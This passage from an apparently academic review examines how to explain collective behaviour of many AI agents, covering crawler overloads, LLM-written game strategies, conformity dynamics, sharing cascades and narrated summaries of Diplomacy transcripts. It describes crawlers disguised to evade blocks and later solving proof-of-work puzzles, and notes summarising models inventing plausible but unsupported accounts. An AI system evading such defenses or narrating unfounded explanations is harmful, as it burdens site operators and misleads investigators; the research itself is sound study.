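Zhu and colleagues consider explanations of a system's parts essential but see three difficulties in combining them to explain a failure of the whole. First, the explanations take different forms, so a map of the pixels that influenced an agent's vision can't be compared directly with a log of its tool calls. Second, errors take time to appear. A mistake in perception may restrict an agent's reasoning two steps later and cause a visible failure only after seven steps. Third, when a system serves many users at once, investigators may have thousands of explanations without knowing which concern the request that failed.

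These difficulties are good reasons to doubt that separate explanations will be enough, but they don't show that the parts can't explain the whole. An investigator could correct the mistake in perception and rerun the system to see whether the failure disappears. Labeling every log entry with the request it belongs to would help with the third difficulty. Both remedies add information about how the parts are connected, which Zhu and colleagues say current methods lack.

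### Crawlers that overload the sites they read

Web crawlers are simple agents, and it is fairly clear why each one does what it does. A crawler downloads web pages and follows their links to find more, and AI companies use crawlers to collect text for training language models. Ryabitsev (2026) suggests in *Creepy crawlies* that they visit git.kernel.org, which hosts the Linux source code, because its history of code changes is a large body of text that is easy to filter for material written before AI.

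Together, crawlers can make such sites unusable. SourceHut (2025), a small company that hosts code, recorded a disruption of 336.5 hours that began on January 23, 2025, and another of 168.5 hours in March. Its status page lists these hours as downtime, although parts of the service kept working. DeVault (2025), in *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, reports dozens of brief outages a week at SourceHut. The crawlers' requests came from tens of thousands of internet addresses, none of which made more than one request in any period DeVault tried to measure.

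An explanation of one crawler would cover why it requested a page, but not why a site went down. An outage depends on how many requests arrive, how much work each takes and how much work the servers can do. Git.kernel.org receives about 6 million requests a day for pages that show individual changes to the code. It blocks about two thirds of them, and 14 to 16 of its 90 processor cores are still constantly busy producing pages for crawlers. At that rate, answering all the requests would occupy about 45 cores on average. Crawlers arrive in waves, and one at twice the average rate would use all 90 cores.

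The way the site stores code adds to the problem. Linux has about 1.48 million recorded changes, and the site hosts 922 largely identical copies of the project, so a crawler that follows every link can request nearly 1.4 billion pages showing the same changes. The site's owners offer the complete history as a single download, but the crawlers ignore it. According to Ryabitsev, though, the site usually goes down because badly designed software-testing systems copy a large project to 20 machines at once, not because of crawlers.

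The crawlers' owners probably did not intend the outages, because an outage also stops crawlers from collecting data. But DeVault says the crawlers are deliberately disguised as ordinary visitors to avoid blocks, and someone who does this can foresee the harm. Outsiders also do not know how many independent owners are involved. In June 2026, SourceHut (2026) attributed a new disruption to "an aggressive botnet", meaning a network of computers under common control. If one owner sent most of the requests, that owner's plan would explain much of the outage, but any single plan would explain less if the requests came from many owners.

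### Strategies written once and played by hundreds

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites the disruption at SourceHut as a real case of the problem it simulates. In the experiment, a language model writes a strategy for a game in plain English, then translates it into computer code. The code plays the game without calling the model again, which makes large groups practical to simulate and lets a person read each agent's complete strategy before the game starts.

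Three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, each wrote 512 strategies per game under instructions to be "Collective", which used words such as "altruistic", and 512 under instructions to be "Selfish". Across three games, this made 9,216 strategies. Each game lasts 20 rounds, and players learn only how many others cooperated in the previous round.

In the public goods game, each player either keeps one point or contributes it, and the group equally shares double the total contributed. In the collective risk game, everyone receives two points if at least half the group contributes, and players who don't contribute keep an extra point. In the common pool game, players take either a small or a double share of a resource that grows back.

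Willis and colleagues scored the total reward of groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 players on a scale from 0% (the worst possible) to 100% (the best). Gemini's strategies for the common pool did well in groups of four, whatever the mix of Collective and Selfish players. But groups of 64 scored only 50% even when every player was Collective.

The way the resource recovers partly explains such failures. If a fraction p of players hold back, the game's equations multiply a small stock by about 1.5p each round, so it recovers only if more than two thirds of the players hold back. In a group of four, the resource survives one player who always takes a double share, but not two. Even a strategy that specifies exactly when its player will hold back doesn't show how many others will do the same. Willis and colleagues don't explain why Gemini's strategies did so much worse in larger groups.

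### One agent more or less

For the public goods game, the paper prints the code of the most typical strategy for each model and attitude. GPT's Collective strategy contributes in the first round, and then whenever at least half the group contributed in the previous round. Its Selfish strategy keeps its point at first and starts contributing after two consecutive rounds in which at least half of the other players contributed. It stops contributing permanently after two consecutive rounds in which fewer than half did, and it keeps its point in the last round.

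Working through the code by hand shows what happens in a group of 64:

| | 32 Collective, 32 Selfish | 31 Collective, 33 Selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors in round 1 | 32 | 31 |
| Contributors in round 2 | 32 | 0 |
| Contributors in rounds 3–19 | 64 | 0 |
| Contributors in round 20 | 32 | 0 |
| Score | 92.5% | 2.4% |

Changing one agent turns almost complete cooperation into almost none. Someone who reads both rules still can't predict which result will occur, because that depends on how many agents follow each rule. In the actual experiment, the strategies varied and the change was less abrupt. For GPT and Claude, the score collapsed when about 40% of the players were Collective.

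Testing each strategy more thoroughly would not remove this problem. Willis and colleagues tested every strategy against all possible behavior by its opponents, but only for four players and seven rounds. That required checking 5,461 situations per strategy, and with 64 players the number would be about 70 billion.

The small-group tests could also mislead. In the common pool, Gemini's Collective strategies cooperated in only 33% of these situations, compared with 51% for Claude's and 67% for GPT's, yet they were the most robust in actual groups of four. The percentages are averages over all possible situations, including many that never arise when the strategies play one another.

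In a further experiment, 512 simulated users chose a model and an attitude for their agents, and tended to copy users whose agents earned more. The experiment ran for 2,000 generations, with agents playing in groups of 4 or 64. The table shows averages over the last 100 generations.

| Game | Score, groups of 4 | Score, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
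|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The payoffs help explain the difference. In the public goods game, contributing a point returns half a point to the contributor in a group of four, but only 0.03 points in a group of 64. Cooperation also has a better chance to succeed in small groups because they are more likely to contain only Collective agents, whose high earnings encourage others to copy them. If half of all users are Collective, about 6% of randomly chosen groups of four contain only Collective agents, compared with about one in 18 quintillion groups of 64.

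The users' habit of copying one another is not in any agent's code, so no one could have predicted from the strategies alone that Selfish agents would take over. But the result depends on the simulation's assumptions. Real users may be loyal to a product, and real agents might communicate or change their strategies when cooperation fails.

### What individual reasons can still explain

The experiments support the claim that agents' reasons are not enough to explain the outcome when the investigator has only one agent's reasons, or has many agents' reasons but doesn't know how the agents affect one another. The claim is weaker when the investigator also has that information. The table for the group of 64 required only two strategies, the number of agents using each, and the rules of the game.

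Individual reasons can still be useful. In a group made up entirely of GPT's typical Selfish agents, no agent ever contributes, because each waits for others to contribute first. Reading one agent's strategy is enough to predict this failure if the reader knows that all the agents share it. Willis and colleagues found nearly the worst possible scores when most agents in a group used GPT's Selfish strategies.

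Gemini's Selfish strategies performed well in the same game even without any Collective players. In the small-group tests, they contributed in 14% of situations, compared with 8% and 9% for the other two models. But they were far more likely than the other models' strategies to contribute in the first round, and the researchers consider this a key reason for the strategies' success. Someone reading the code could have noticed this difference, but its importance becomes clear only when the agents play together.

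The reasons for the crawling also helped suggest a remedy. If the crawlers' owners want cheap data, requiring more computation for each page should discourage them. Both git.kernel.org and SourceHut installed Anubis, a program that makes a visitor's computer solve a small mathematical puzzle before it can load a page. According to Ryabitsev, the crawlers stopped at once but returned after a few months, able to solve the puzzles. A harder puzzle kept them out for a few more months. SourceHut considered the problem solved in March 2025, but the crawlers behind the June 2026 disruption got past its usual defenses.

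If crawlers' owners only wanted cheap data, we would also expect their crawlers to use the free download of the complete code history, which would cost everyone less. They don't, so the desire for cheap data can't fully explain even a single crawler's behavior. Perhaps the owners use one general program for every website and have never adapted it to sites that host code.

An investigator studying a large population of personal agents could read a sample of transcripts to learn which rules the agents follow and how common each rule is. A random sample of 1,000 agents would estimate the share following a rule to within about three percentage points. That may be accurate enough when the population is far from a tipping point. But if cooperation collapses when fewer than 50% of agents follow the rule, and the true share is 49%, the investigator could understand every agent in the sample and still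 predict the wrong outcome.

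## Predicting a population from the measured responses of one agent

Another way to predict what a population will do is to measure how its agents respond to situations, ignoring their reasons, including the ones they state. A researcher puts one agent in the same situation many times, records how often it picks each action, and repeats this for other situations. The result is a response function, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. Mean-field theory then predicts what a large group will do by assuming that each agent responds to the average conditions around it instead of to every other agent.

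Predicting a population from one agent's measured responses often becomes more accurate as the population grows, because chance matters less in large groups. But the measurements have to cover everything the agents respond to, and the prediction doesn't show which agents caused the outcome.

### Following the majority

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) studies a very simple choice between two meaningless opinions. Every agent starts with one of them. At each step, one agent receives a list of all the others with their current opinions and picks an opinion for itself. The researchers tested ten language models in groups of up to 1,000 agents.

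Let m be the lead of the first opinion, meaning the share of agents that hold it minus the share that hold the other. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent picks the first opinion was close to

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how closely an agent follows the majority. At β = 0, the agent picks at random.

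Every agent sees nearly the same list, so all agents have nearly the same probability of picking the first opinion. As they update, the lead moves toward 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh(βm), and it stops moving when

m = tanh(βm).

If β is at most 1, the only solution is m = 0, an even split. If β is above 1, an even split is unstable and the group drifts toward a majority for one side. About 83% of agents end up on the same side at β = 1.2, and about 98% at β = 2.

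Complete agreement requires a larger β in larger groups. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent picks the other opinion with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters. That number is below one only if β exceeds (ln N)/2, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

In 20 runs with 50 agents, groups of Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo agents always reached complete agreement, and groups of Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did. For most models, β fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues used this decline to estimate the size beyond which a group would practically never agree. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

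These size limits do not apply to every model. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that the majority force of three newer models, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, stayed about the same or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents.

### Conventions among agents that remember

The agents in these groups had no memory, which made their responses easy to measure. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) gave each agent a memory of its last five interactions. In each interaction, two randomly paired agents each picked a name from a list, gaining points if the names matched and losing points if they didn't. Nobody told the agents that they belonged to a larger group. Groups of 24 agents settled on a shared name with all four language models, and so did larger groups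 of up to 200.

The groups often favored one name even though a single agent showed no clear preference at first. With two names, Q and M, an agent running on Llama 3.1 70B picked M 51% of the time in its first interaction, which is not statistically different from an even split. By the third interaction, it picked M 56% of the time. The agents had begun to respond differently to memories that were identical except that the names were swapped. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, next picked M 85% of the time. With the names swapped in its memory, it picked Q only 45% of the time. A researcher who tested the agent only with an empty memory would have missed this difference and could not have predicted which name the group would adopt.

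*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measures an agent's response to every possible memory. The agent and its partner each use one of two words, so each past interaction has four possible combinations. An agent that remembers up to five interactions therefore has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories.

Their theory tracks xₖ, the share of agents that have memory k:

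dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j).

Here, Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term removes agents that had memory k before their latest interaction, and the sum adds those that have it afterward.

The theory describes an infinitely large population, and simulations came closer to its predictions as the number of agents grew. For one pair of words, populations of GPT-4o agents settled on the favored word in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and practically all runs with 1,000. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

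Even with an accurate response function, a mean-field theory that ignores who has met whom may predict the wrong outcome. Passaro and colleagues used the same measured responses to simulate agents on different networks. In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most runs on every network. But GPT-4o agents chose "tall" over "short" in at least 99.5% of runs when everyone could meet everyone, and "short" in at least 94.5% when each agent had four fixed neighbors. The mean-field theory treats these two populations alike, so it would predict the wrong word for one of them.

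### How many contacts have shared, and out of how many

Agents on a social network see what their own contacts do, and some have far more contacts than others. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) tested whether measurements of one agent can predict how a post spreads through such a network. They used four political posts: two about migration, one about defunding the police and one that read "Everybody should have the right to own a gun."

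At the start of a simulation, a random group of agents, called the seed, has already shared the post. When some of an agent's contacts share it, the agent receives a prompt with the post and the number of its contacts that support it, such as 2 out of 10. The prompt describes the agent as a social media user trying to maximize engagement. The agent answers yes or no to whether it will share the post. If it declines, it gets another chance each time one more contact shares, but it has no memory of its earlier answers. An agent that has shared the post can't undo this.

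All agents ran on Mistral 7B, a small open model. Baumann and Starnini measured f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares when m of its k contacts have shared, by giving the model each prompt 200 times. They did this for 147 values of k between 1 and 155, which took about two million queries per post.

An agent's probability of sharing a post depended on how many contacts it had, as well as on the fraction of them that had shared it. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had shared it, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post.

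The posts differed most for agents with few contacts:

| Post | Chance of sharing if 1 of 2 contacts has | If 1 of 3 has | Fraction of 20 contacts that makes sharing as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit migration | 41% | 20% | 29% |
| Stop migration | 4% | 2% | 34% |
| Defund the police | 69% | 23% | 32% |
| Right to own a gun | 100% | 82% | 28% |

### From one answer to a cascade

The function f describes one answer, but an agent with m sharing contacts has had up to m chances to share. The probability that it has shared by then is one minus the probability that it declined every time:

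F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

For example, if an agent has a 20% chance of sharing after one contact shares, and a 50% chance after a second does if it hasn't shared already, F is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%.

Baumann and Starnini then put F into a theory of cascades that Gleeson and Cahalane published in 2007. Let q be the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that has shared. Either that agent was in the seed, which has probability ρ, or enough of its other contacts persuaded it. It has k − 1 other contacts, and each of them has also shared with probability q. This gives

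q = ρ + (1 − ρ) Σₖ wₖ Σₘ B(m; k − 1, q) F(m, k).

The weight wₖ is the fraction of links that lead to an agent with k contacts, and B is the binomial probability that m of the other k − 1 contacts have shared. To solve the equation, a program starts with q = 0 and repeatedly replaces q with the value of the right-hand side until q stops changing. A similar sum over all k contacts then gives the final fraction of agents that have shared the post.

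This is a mean-field theory because it uses the same q for every contact. It also treats an agent's contacts as independent. The independence assumption is reasonable for the networks in the study but less accurate where an agent's contacts are often connected to each other.

The gun-rights post shows how the calculation predicts a tipping point. On a sparse random network, where agents have two contacts on average, about 27% of links lead to an agent with two contacts and another 27% to one with three. An agent reached through one link can pass the post on through its others, so the number of further agents that each new sharer persuades on its own is

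0.27 × 1 × 1.00 + 0.27 × 2 × 0.82 ≈ 0.71.

Agents with more contacts raise the total to 0.79. For the other three posts, it is between 0.03 and 0.33.

A total above 1 would let even a tiny seed spread through much of the network. At 0.79, chains of sharing eventually die out on their own, but they are long enough that some agents see a second contact share and get another chance to share the post themselves. The theory predicts that with a seed of 1.6% of agents, these second chances are just enough to keep the cascade going, and its final size jumps to about 73% of agents. For the other posts on this network, the final size grows gradually with the seed.

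### Prediction against simulation

Baumann and Starnini compared these predictions with full simulations in which the language model answered every prompt. They used 1,000 agents on three networks: the sparse one, a denser random one averaging five contacts per agent, and one with hubs. In the network with hubs, most agents have three to five contacts but a few have dozens. They ran 100 simulations for each seed size. The table compares the number of seeds needed for a cascade to reach half of the agents.

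| Network | Post | Predicted seed | Seed in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Right to own a gun | 1.6% | about 3% |
| Denser | Easiest to spread | 5.8% | 5.9% |
| Denser | Hardest to spread | 21.1% | 20.6% |
| With hubs | Easiest to spread | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| With hubs | Hardest to spread | 13.3% | 14.7% |

The predictions for the denser network are very close. The gun-rights prediction for the sparse network is off by almost a factor of two. The smallest seed in the full simulations was 2%, so no run tested 1.6%. Some error is likely in such a small population. With only 16 seeds, chance can determine whether a cascade occurs, and averaging successful and failed runs turns a sudden jump into a slope. Baumann and Starnini attribute most deviations near tipping points to the limited number of agents.

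This doesn't explain all the errors. The post about defunding the police spread slightly earlier in the full simulations than the measured responses predicted, even when the researchers replaced the theory with simulations that drew each answer at random from f. Small errors in f may have contributed, because a network amplifies them near a tipping point.

The overall agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the simulated agents receive exactly the same prompts as in the measurement and have no other information, so f should describe them completely. The experiment shows that the theory can combine such responses correctly, but not that it would work for agents with private files and long conversation histories.

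The more informative result is that the predictions failed when the researchers left out the number of contacts, k. They averaged the response curves for all values of k and used that average for every agent. On the network with hubs, only 11% of agents have ten or more contacts, but values of k from ten up make up 94% of those averaged. Agents with many contacts share a post when a smaller fraction of their contacts has shared it, so the average made agents too easy to persuade. It predicted that a seed of 1% or less would be enough for every post, but the full calculation requires between 4.4% and 13.3%.

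For the gun-rights post on the sparse network, the error was in the opposite direction. The average gave an agent a 45% chance of sharing when one of its three contacts had, instead of 82%, and the prediction missed the large cascade. Since the direction of the error depends on the post, no single correction can fix it. Giving common values of k more weight reduced the average error in the final size from 14% of the population to about 8%.

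Measuring the response in one large group, as De Marzo and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem either. A seed of 0.5% set off a large cascade in every case when every agent responded to the fraction of its contacts sharing the post as if it had 155 contacts, but the post hardly spread when every agent responded to the number of sharing contacts in the same way.

### How the measurements multiply

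For 1,000 agents, measuring f for every number of contacts takes more queries than a full simulation. Agents on the network with hubs have about six contacts on average and answer at most once per contact, so a simulation needs no more than 6,000 queries. Two million queries would be enough for more than 300 simulations. Measuring f becomes worthwhile for studying many networks or a much larger population, because the same f works for any network whose agents have numbers of contacts that it covers.

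But in this type of network, the best-connected agent typically has ten times as many contacts when the population is 100 times larger, which raises the number of combinations of m and k about a hundredfold. A researcher would have to measure some combinations and estimate the rest. Baumann and Starnini consider it an open question whether the responses are regular enough to allow such estimates.

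The study also used identical agents with one short prompt. If the response depends on an agent's persona, model and memory as well, a complete measurement has to cover every combination. The table assumes ten personas, three models and the memory that Flint and colleagues used, with 200 queries per combination.

| What the measurement covers | Multiplied by | Queries per post |
|---|---|---|
| Number of contacts, and how many have shared | | 2 million |
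| Ten personas | 10 | 20 million |
| Three language models | 3 | 60 million |
| Memory of up to five interactions | 1,365 | 82 billion |

Increasing the memory to ten interactions would raise the last figure to about 84 trillion. Flint and colleagues needed far fewer queries because they read the probabilities of both words directly from the model's output instead of sampling answers, but doing the same here would remove only the factor of 200. Real agents also remember free text, which has far more possible states than five pairs of words.

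The table still assumes that it doesn't matter which contacts have shared. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) found in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* that it can matter. They had seven open models classify short texts. When two models disagreed, one read the other's answer and explanation and decided again. GPT-OSS 20B was 17% to 79% less open to influence from a different model than from a copy of itself, depending on the task. Llama 70B was 13% to 27% more open to influence from different models. Measurements among copies of one model may therefore be wrong for a mixed population.

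An agent with ten contacts has 11 possible values of m, from zero to ten. If each contact runs on one of three models and each model has a different influence, there are 3,003 combinations of how many contacts run on each model and how many of those have shared. Some of the differences in influence between models may be small enough to ignore. Laustsen and colleagues found that the strength of influence varied about twice as much with the model receiving the message as with the one sending it.

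Another option is to fit a formula to observed runs instead of measuring every combination. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) does this for groups of 32 agents, each with its own persona. The agents debated math problems and political statements over eight rounds, and each connection between them was labeled friendly or unfriendly. In the formula, an agent's next opinion depends on its own leaning, estimated from its persona and the question, and on the opinions of its friendly and unfriendly contacts.

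On new questions, the formula predicted an agent's next opinion with 75% to 86% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell to between 61% and 77% when it had to predict all eight rounds from the starting opinions alone. In a group of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it predicted the next opinion with 80% to 82% accuracy. A simpler mean-field formula, in which each agent responds to the average opinion of the whole group, reached only 54% to 74% in the groups of 32.

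These results suggest that researchers can account for some differences between agents without measuring every combination. However, fitting the formula requires records of many runs with known connections, while measuring a model's responses requires only access to the model.

The cascade theory has an advantage for studying an open population because it needs no list of agents or tasks. Agents can join and leave between cascades without affecting the prediction, as long as the mix of agents and contacts stays the same. But the prediction still requires knowing that mix. For personal agents such as Meta's, an outside researcher would have to guess how many others each agent deals with, what its instructions are and what it remembers.

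### Whether predicting a tipping point explains it

For the gun-rights post, the theory traces the large cascade on the sparse network to agents with two or three contacts, which usually share once a single contact has. It can also show what would have changed the outcome. If agents with three contacts had responded as they did to the post about limiting migration, with a 20% chance of sharing instead of 82%, each new sharer would have persuaded about 0.45 agents on its own instead of 0.79. This kind of explanation includes how the agents are connected, which an account of one agent's reasons leaves out.

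This method doesn't explain why the agents respond as they do. Mistral 7B might favor the opinion in the gun-rights post, or something about the wording might make it say yes. Baumann and Starnini did not test other wordings. Someone who wants to know whether a similar post would spread has to measure the responses to that post.

Two explanations can also fit the same response function. De Marzo and colleagues link the weaker majority force in larger groups to the social side of the task, because the models they tested could count items in long lists about equally well. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the weaker force to agents misjudging small majorities in long lists. In its tests, agents recognized a large majority perfectly at every group size, and only their response to a slight majority weakened as groups grew.

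If large groups lose agreement because agents misread the list, giving the agents a total should restore it, but a total may not help if the cause is social. But misreading can't explain every effect of group size, since Baumann and Starnini's agents received totals and still responded differently depending on how many contacts they had.

A prediction that is correct for the population may also be wrong for a particular run. El and colleagues ran each group four times with the same agents, question and connections, and the runs often ended in different kinds of outcome. Their formula predicted how common each kind was to within about three to five percentage points on average, but it did not predict which kind a given group would reach.

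This matters when someone asks who was responsible for an outcome, such as the spread of a false claim through a population of agents. The cascade theory treats all agents with three contacts as interchangeable, so it can't identify the agent that brought the claim to a new part of the network. Dividing the total among the agents, as in the Bluesky study, wouldn't show who persuaded whom either.

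The theory is more useful for judging what a platform could have foreseen. If the platform had measured its agents' responses, it could have known that a claim shared by a few agents would reach most of them. It could also have tested whether hiding the number of sharers would prevent this. But the theory doesn't determine how to divide the blame among the platform, the developer of the language model, the author of the claim and the owners of the agents that shared it first.

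Baumann and Starnini show that, in their simple setting, each agent behaves as if it had drawn a fixed threshold at the start and shares once that many of its contacts have. From a detailed log of the run, an investigator can work out the threshold of every agent that was persuaded to share. This could help answer some of the remaining questions, such as what would have happened if one agent had never shared. Agents that declined throughout would still have declined, because they would have seen no more contacts share than they actually did. The recorded thresholds determine what the other agents would have done.

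An investigator could therefore test the effect of any agent or group of agents without running the language model again. This works only because the agents have no memory and can't take a post back. The investigator would also need to know which agents were connected and what each one saw before it answered. For personal agents, that information is spread across millions of users' private records.

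## Language models that summarise what agents did

The cascade theory predicts how many agents will share a post. A language model can instead describe in words what a population did, based on the agents' trajectories. This method, called narration, needs only records, not a simulator or access to the policies. It works for any agent whose behavior can be put into text, such as a robot, a game player or another language model. When there are too many records to read at once, the model can summarize each one, then summarize groups of summaries, and continue until a single report is left.

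These advantages make narration the obvious method to try on a population of thousands or millions of agents. But a language model can write a convincing account even when the records don't support it, and every round of summarizing discards most of its input.

### A decision path instead of raw records

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, try to reduce hallucination by giving the language model a simple model of the agent's behavior. Their main test has two agents on a grid of 20 rooms. An engineer clears rubble, which may hide victims, and a medic treats the victims.

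A program trains a decision tree to imitate an agent, much as Kravaris and colleagues did for the Spanish flights. To explain one action, it follows the tree from the top down to that action and lists every test on the way. The list might show that the engineer checked for unexplored rooms but not for rubble. A template turns this decision path into text, and a language model uses that text to write the explanation.

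The researchers wrote the agents' strategies by hand, so they knew which explanations were right. Under the Rescue strategy, agents deal with rubble and victims as they find them. Under Search, they explore every room first. Under a third strategy, they follow a fixed route and ignore everything else. GPT-4 explained the agents' actions from the decision path, from a sample of the agent's situations and actions, or from neither. A human expert then checked 20 explanations for each condition. The table shows how often the explanations identified the strategy. The first two rows cover only moments when Rescue and Search lead to the same move.

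| Actual strategy | Decision path | Sample of records | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed route | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 apparently assumed that agents on a rescue mission were rescuing people. This error is worrying for anyone studying emergent behavior, because the behavior that needs explaining often doesn't fit the agents' task.

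For the fixed route, GPT-4 predicted the next move more than half the time from the sample of records, but it never gave the right reason. Accurate predictions therefore don't guarantee that a narration is faithful.

In a study with 29 participants, people predicted an agent's next move better with path-based explanations than with record-based ones, and about as well as with explanations by a human expert. But they had no significant preference for the path-based explanations. In interviews, some said that a record-based explanation didn't match the agent's strategy, but they liked it at least as much because it could have been true of a different agent. The statements participants marked as false had no significant relation to the ones that were false, so asking readers to watch for errors is a poor safeguard.

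The decision tree gives up some of narration's advantages. Training it requires being able to run the agent, because the procedure queries the agent for what it would do in situations the tree reaches, although Zhang and colleagues describe their method as needing only observed behavior. The tree also needs structured inputs, such as a list of explored rooms, while a language-model agent works from free text. Each path explains one action by one agent, and 10,000 agents with different policies would need 10,000 trees. Zhang and colleagues also concede that the explanation is not guaranteed to match how the agent really decides.

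### From Diplomacy transcripts to hypotheses

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, have language models read the transcripts directly. They wanted to know how a language model's behavior changed as they trained it to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate by message, form alliances and sometimes betray one another.

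The data came from two training runs of 25 steps each. The model played 128 games at every step, producing 6,400 transcripts in total. Each transcript has about 50,000 tokens and contains the trained player's reasoning, messages and orders, as well as updates on the game state.

For a sample of these games, Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced each transcript to a timeline of about 10,000 tokens, then merged each set of 36 timelines from the same training step into one summary of about the same length. The researchers gave 50 of these summaries to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and asked how the player's behavior had changed. It produced 14 hypotheses, including that the player increasingly opposed Germany and that it had less trouble with its tools.

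The rival method also starts from transcripts. It feeds them to another language model, Gemma 3, and uses a sparse autoencoder to find which of about 262,000 features are active in each passage. These features describe the text as Gemma processes it, so they are not direct evidence of the internal activity of the player that wrote it. A program looks for features that became more or less active during training. A language model then describes these features, drops the uninteresting ones and groups those that capture similar behavior. One group combines four features for an imperial persona, with references to Napoleon and royal titles.

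### Popular hypotheses that rarely helped

Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing which method had produced them. For each one, they answered yes or no on whether it was worth exploring and whether they could easily apply it to new examples. They rated the narrated hypotheses highest.

Yan and colleagues then tested whether the hypotheses were useful. They showed language models two excerpts of 250 tokens, one from the first five training steps and one from the last five, and asked which came earlier or later. The models answered once without a hypothesis and once with one. In a separate study, 32 people did a similar task.

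| | Narrated | Single features | Grouped features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' rating for helpfulness | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Experts' rating for clarity | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Significantly helped a language model | 3 of 14 | 9 of 20 | 26 of 29 |
| Raised people's accuracy | 1 of 6 | not tested | 7 of 12 |

The experts' favorites did worst in both tests. As with the charts and animations of robot teams, people's ratings poorly predicted what would help them.

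The gap between the methods is less certain than it looks in the table. In the main test, the researchers took one excerpt from the period when the behavior was supposed to be more common, choosing a passage that showed it, and picked the other excerpt at random. A model that relied on the hypothesis and recognized the behavior would answer correctly even if the behavior had not become more common. The test therefore mainly measures whether a short excerpt is enough to recognize the behavior. When the researchers picked both excerpts at random, narrated hypotheses raised accuracy by an average of 8.3 percentage points and features by 7.0, so narration did at least as well by this measure.

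Another difference between the methods is that every feature had to correlate with training before it became a hypothesis, while the 14 narrated hypotheses went through no such check.

The human study was small, with only about eight answers per hypothesis. Without a hypothesis, people were right 48% of the time, about what guessing would give. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap this large in favor of the features about 12% of the time. Still, some hypotheses made people less accurate in this sample, and nobody who was told that the player's trouble with tools decreased answered correctly.

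Yan and colleagues suggest that short excerpts put narrated hypotheses at a disadvantage because the hypotheses often concern strategy over a whole game. An excerpt of 250 tokens is 0.5% of a transcript, so it can't show whether a player was eliminated early and will seldom contain both a promise and the move that broke it. This defense is reasonable, but it doesn't cover every failure, since trouble with a tool should be visible in a few lines. Repeating the test with much longer excerpts would show how many of the failures are due to excerpt length.

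The two methods also detected different behaviours. The features captured imperial role-play, ultimatums and the player's self-correction in mid-thought, most of which the summaries missed. Coordinated alliances against Germany came from the summaries. This hypothesis was the closest to describing what several players did together, and the only one from the summaries that improved people's accuracy, which rose to 89%.

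### More transcripts, but no more interaction

Yan and colleagues had 6,400 transcripts, but no game had more than seven players. The experiment shows that narration can process many records of small groups, but not that it can explain one large group.

Other large studies of transcripts have the same limitation. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collected 345,667 trajectories from 80 language models, but removed multi-agent runs before the analysis because their structure was not linear. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic used to analyze a million conversations, each between one user and one assistant.

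Summaries are harder to merge when agents interact, because the evidence of an interaction is spread across more than one record. Suppose one agent sends a false claim and another acts on it. If a program sorts a million summaries into random groups of 36, the chance that these two agents' summaries end up in the same group is 35 in 999,999, or about 0.0035%. If they are in different groups, neither group's model receives both summaries, so the claim appears to have no consequences and the decision appears strange, with no clear origin. To keep such pairs together, the program would have to group summaries by which agents contacted each other, which requires a map of the contacts.

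### What a million transcripts become

A million transcripts as long as those from Diplomacy would contain 5 × 10¹⁰ tokens. The table shows the result of applying the same procedure to them, with 10,000 tokens per summary and 36 summaries per merge. The last column is the total length divided by a million, which gives the number of tokens left for each agent.

| Stage | Texts | Total tokens | Tokens per agent |
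|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 1,000,000 | 50 billion | 50,000 |
| Individual summaries | 1,000,000 | 10 billion | 10,000 |
| First merge | 27,778 | 278 million | 278 |
| Second merge | 772 | 7.7 million | 8 |
| Third merge | 22 | 220,000 | 0.2 |
| Fourth merge | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

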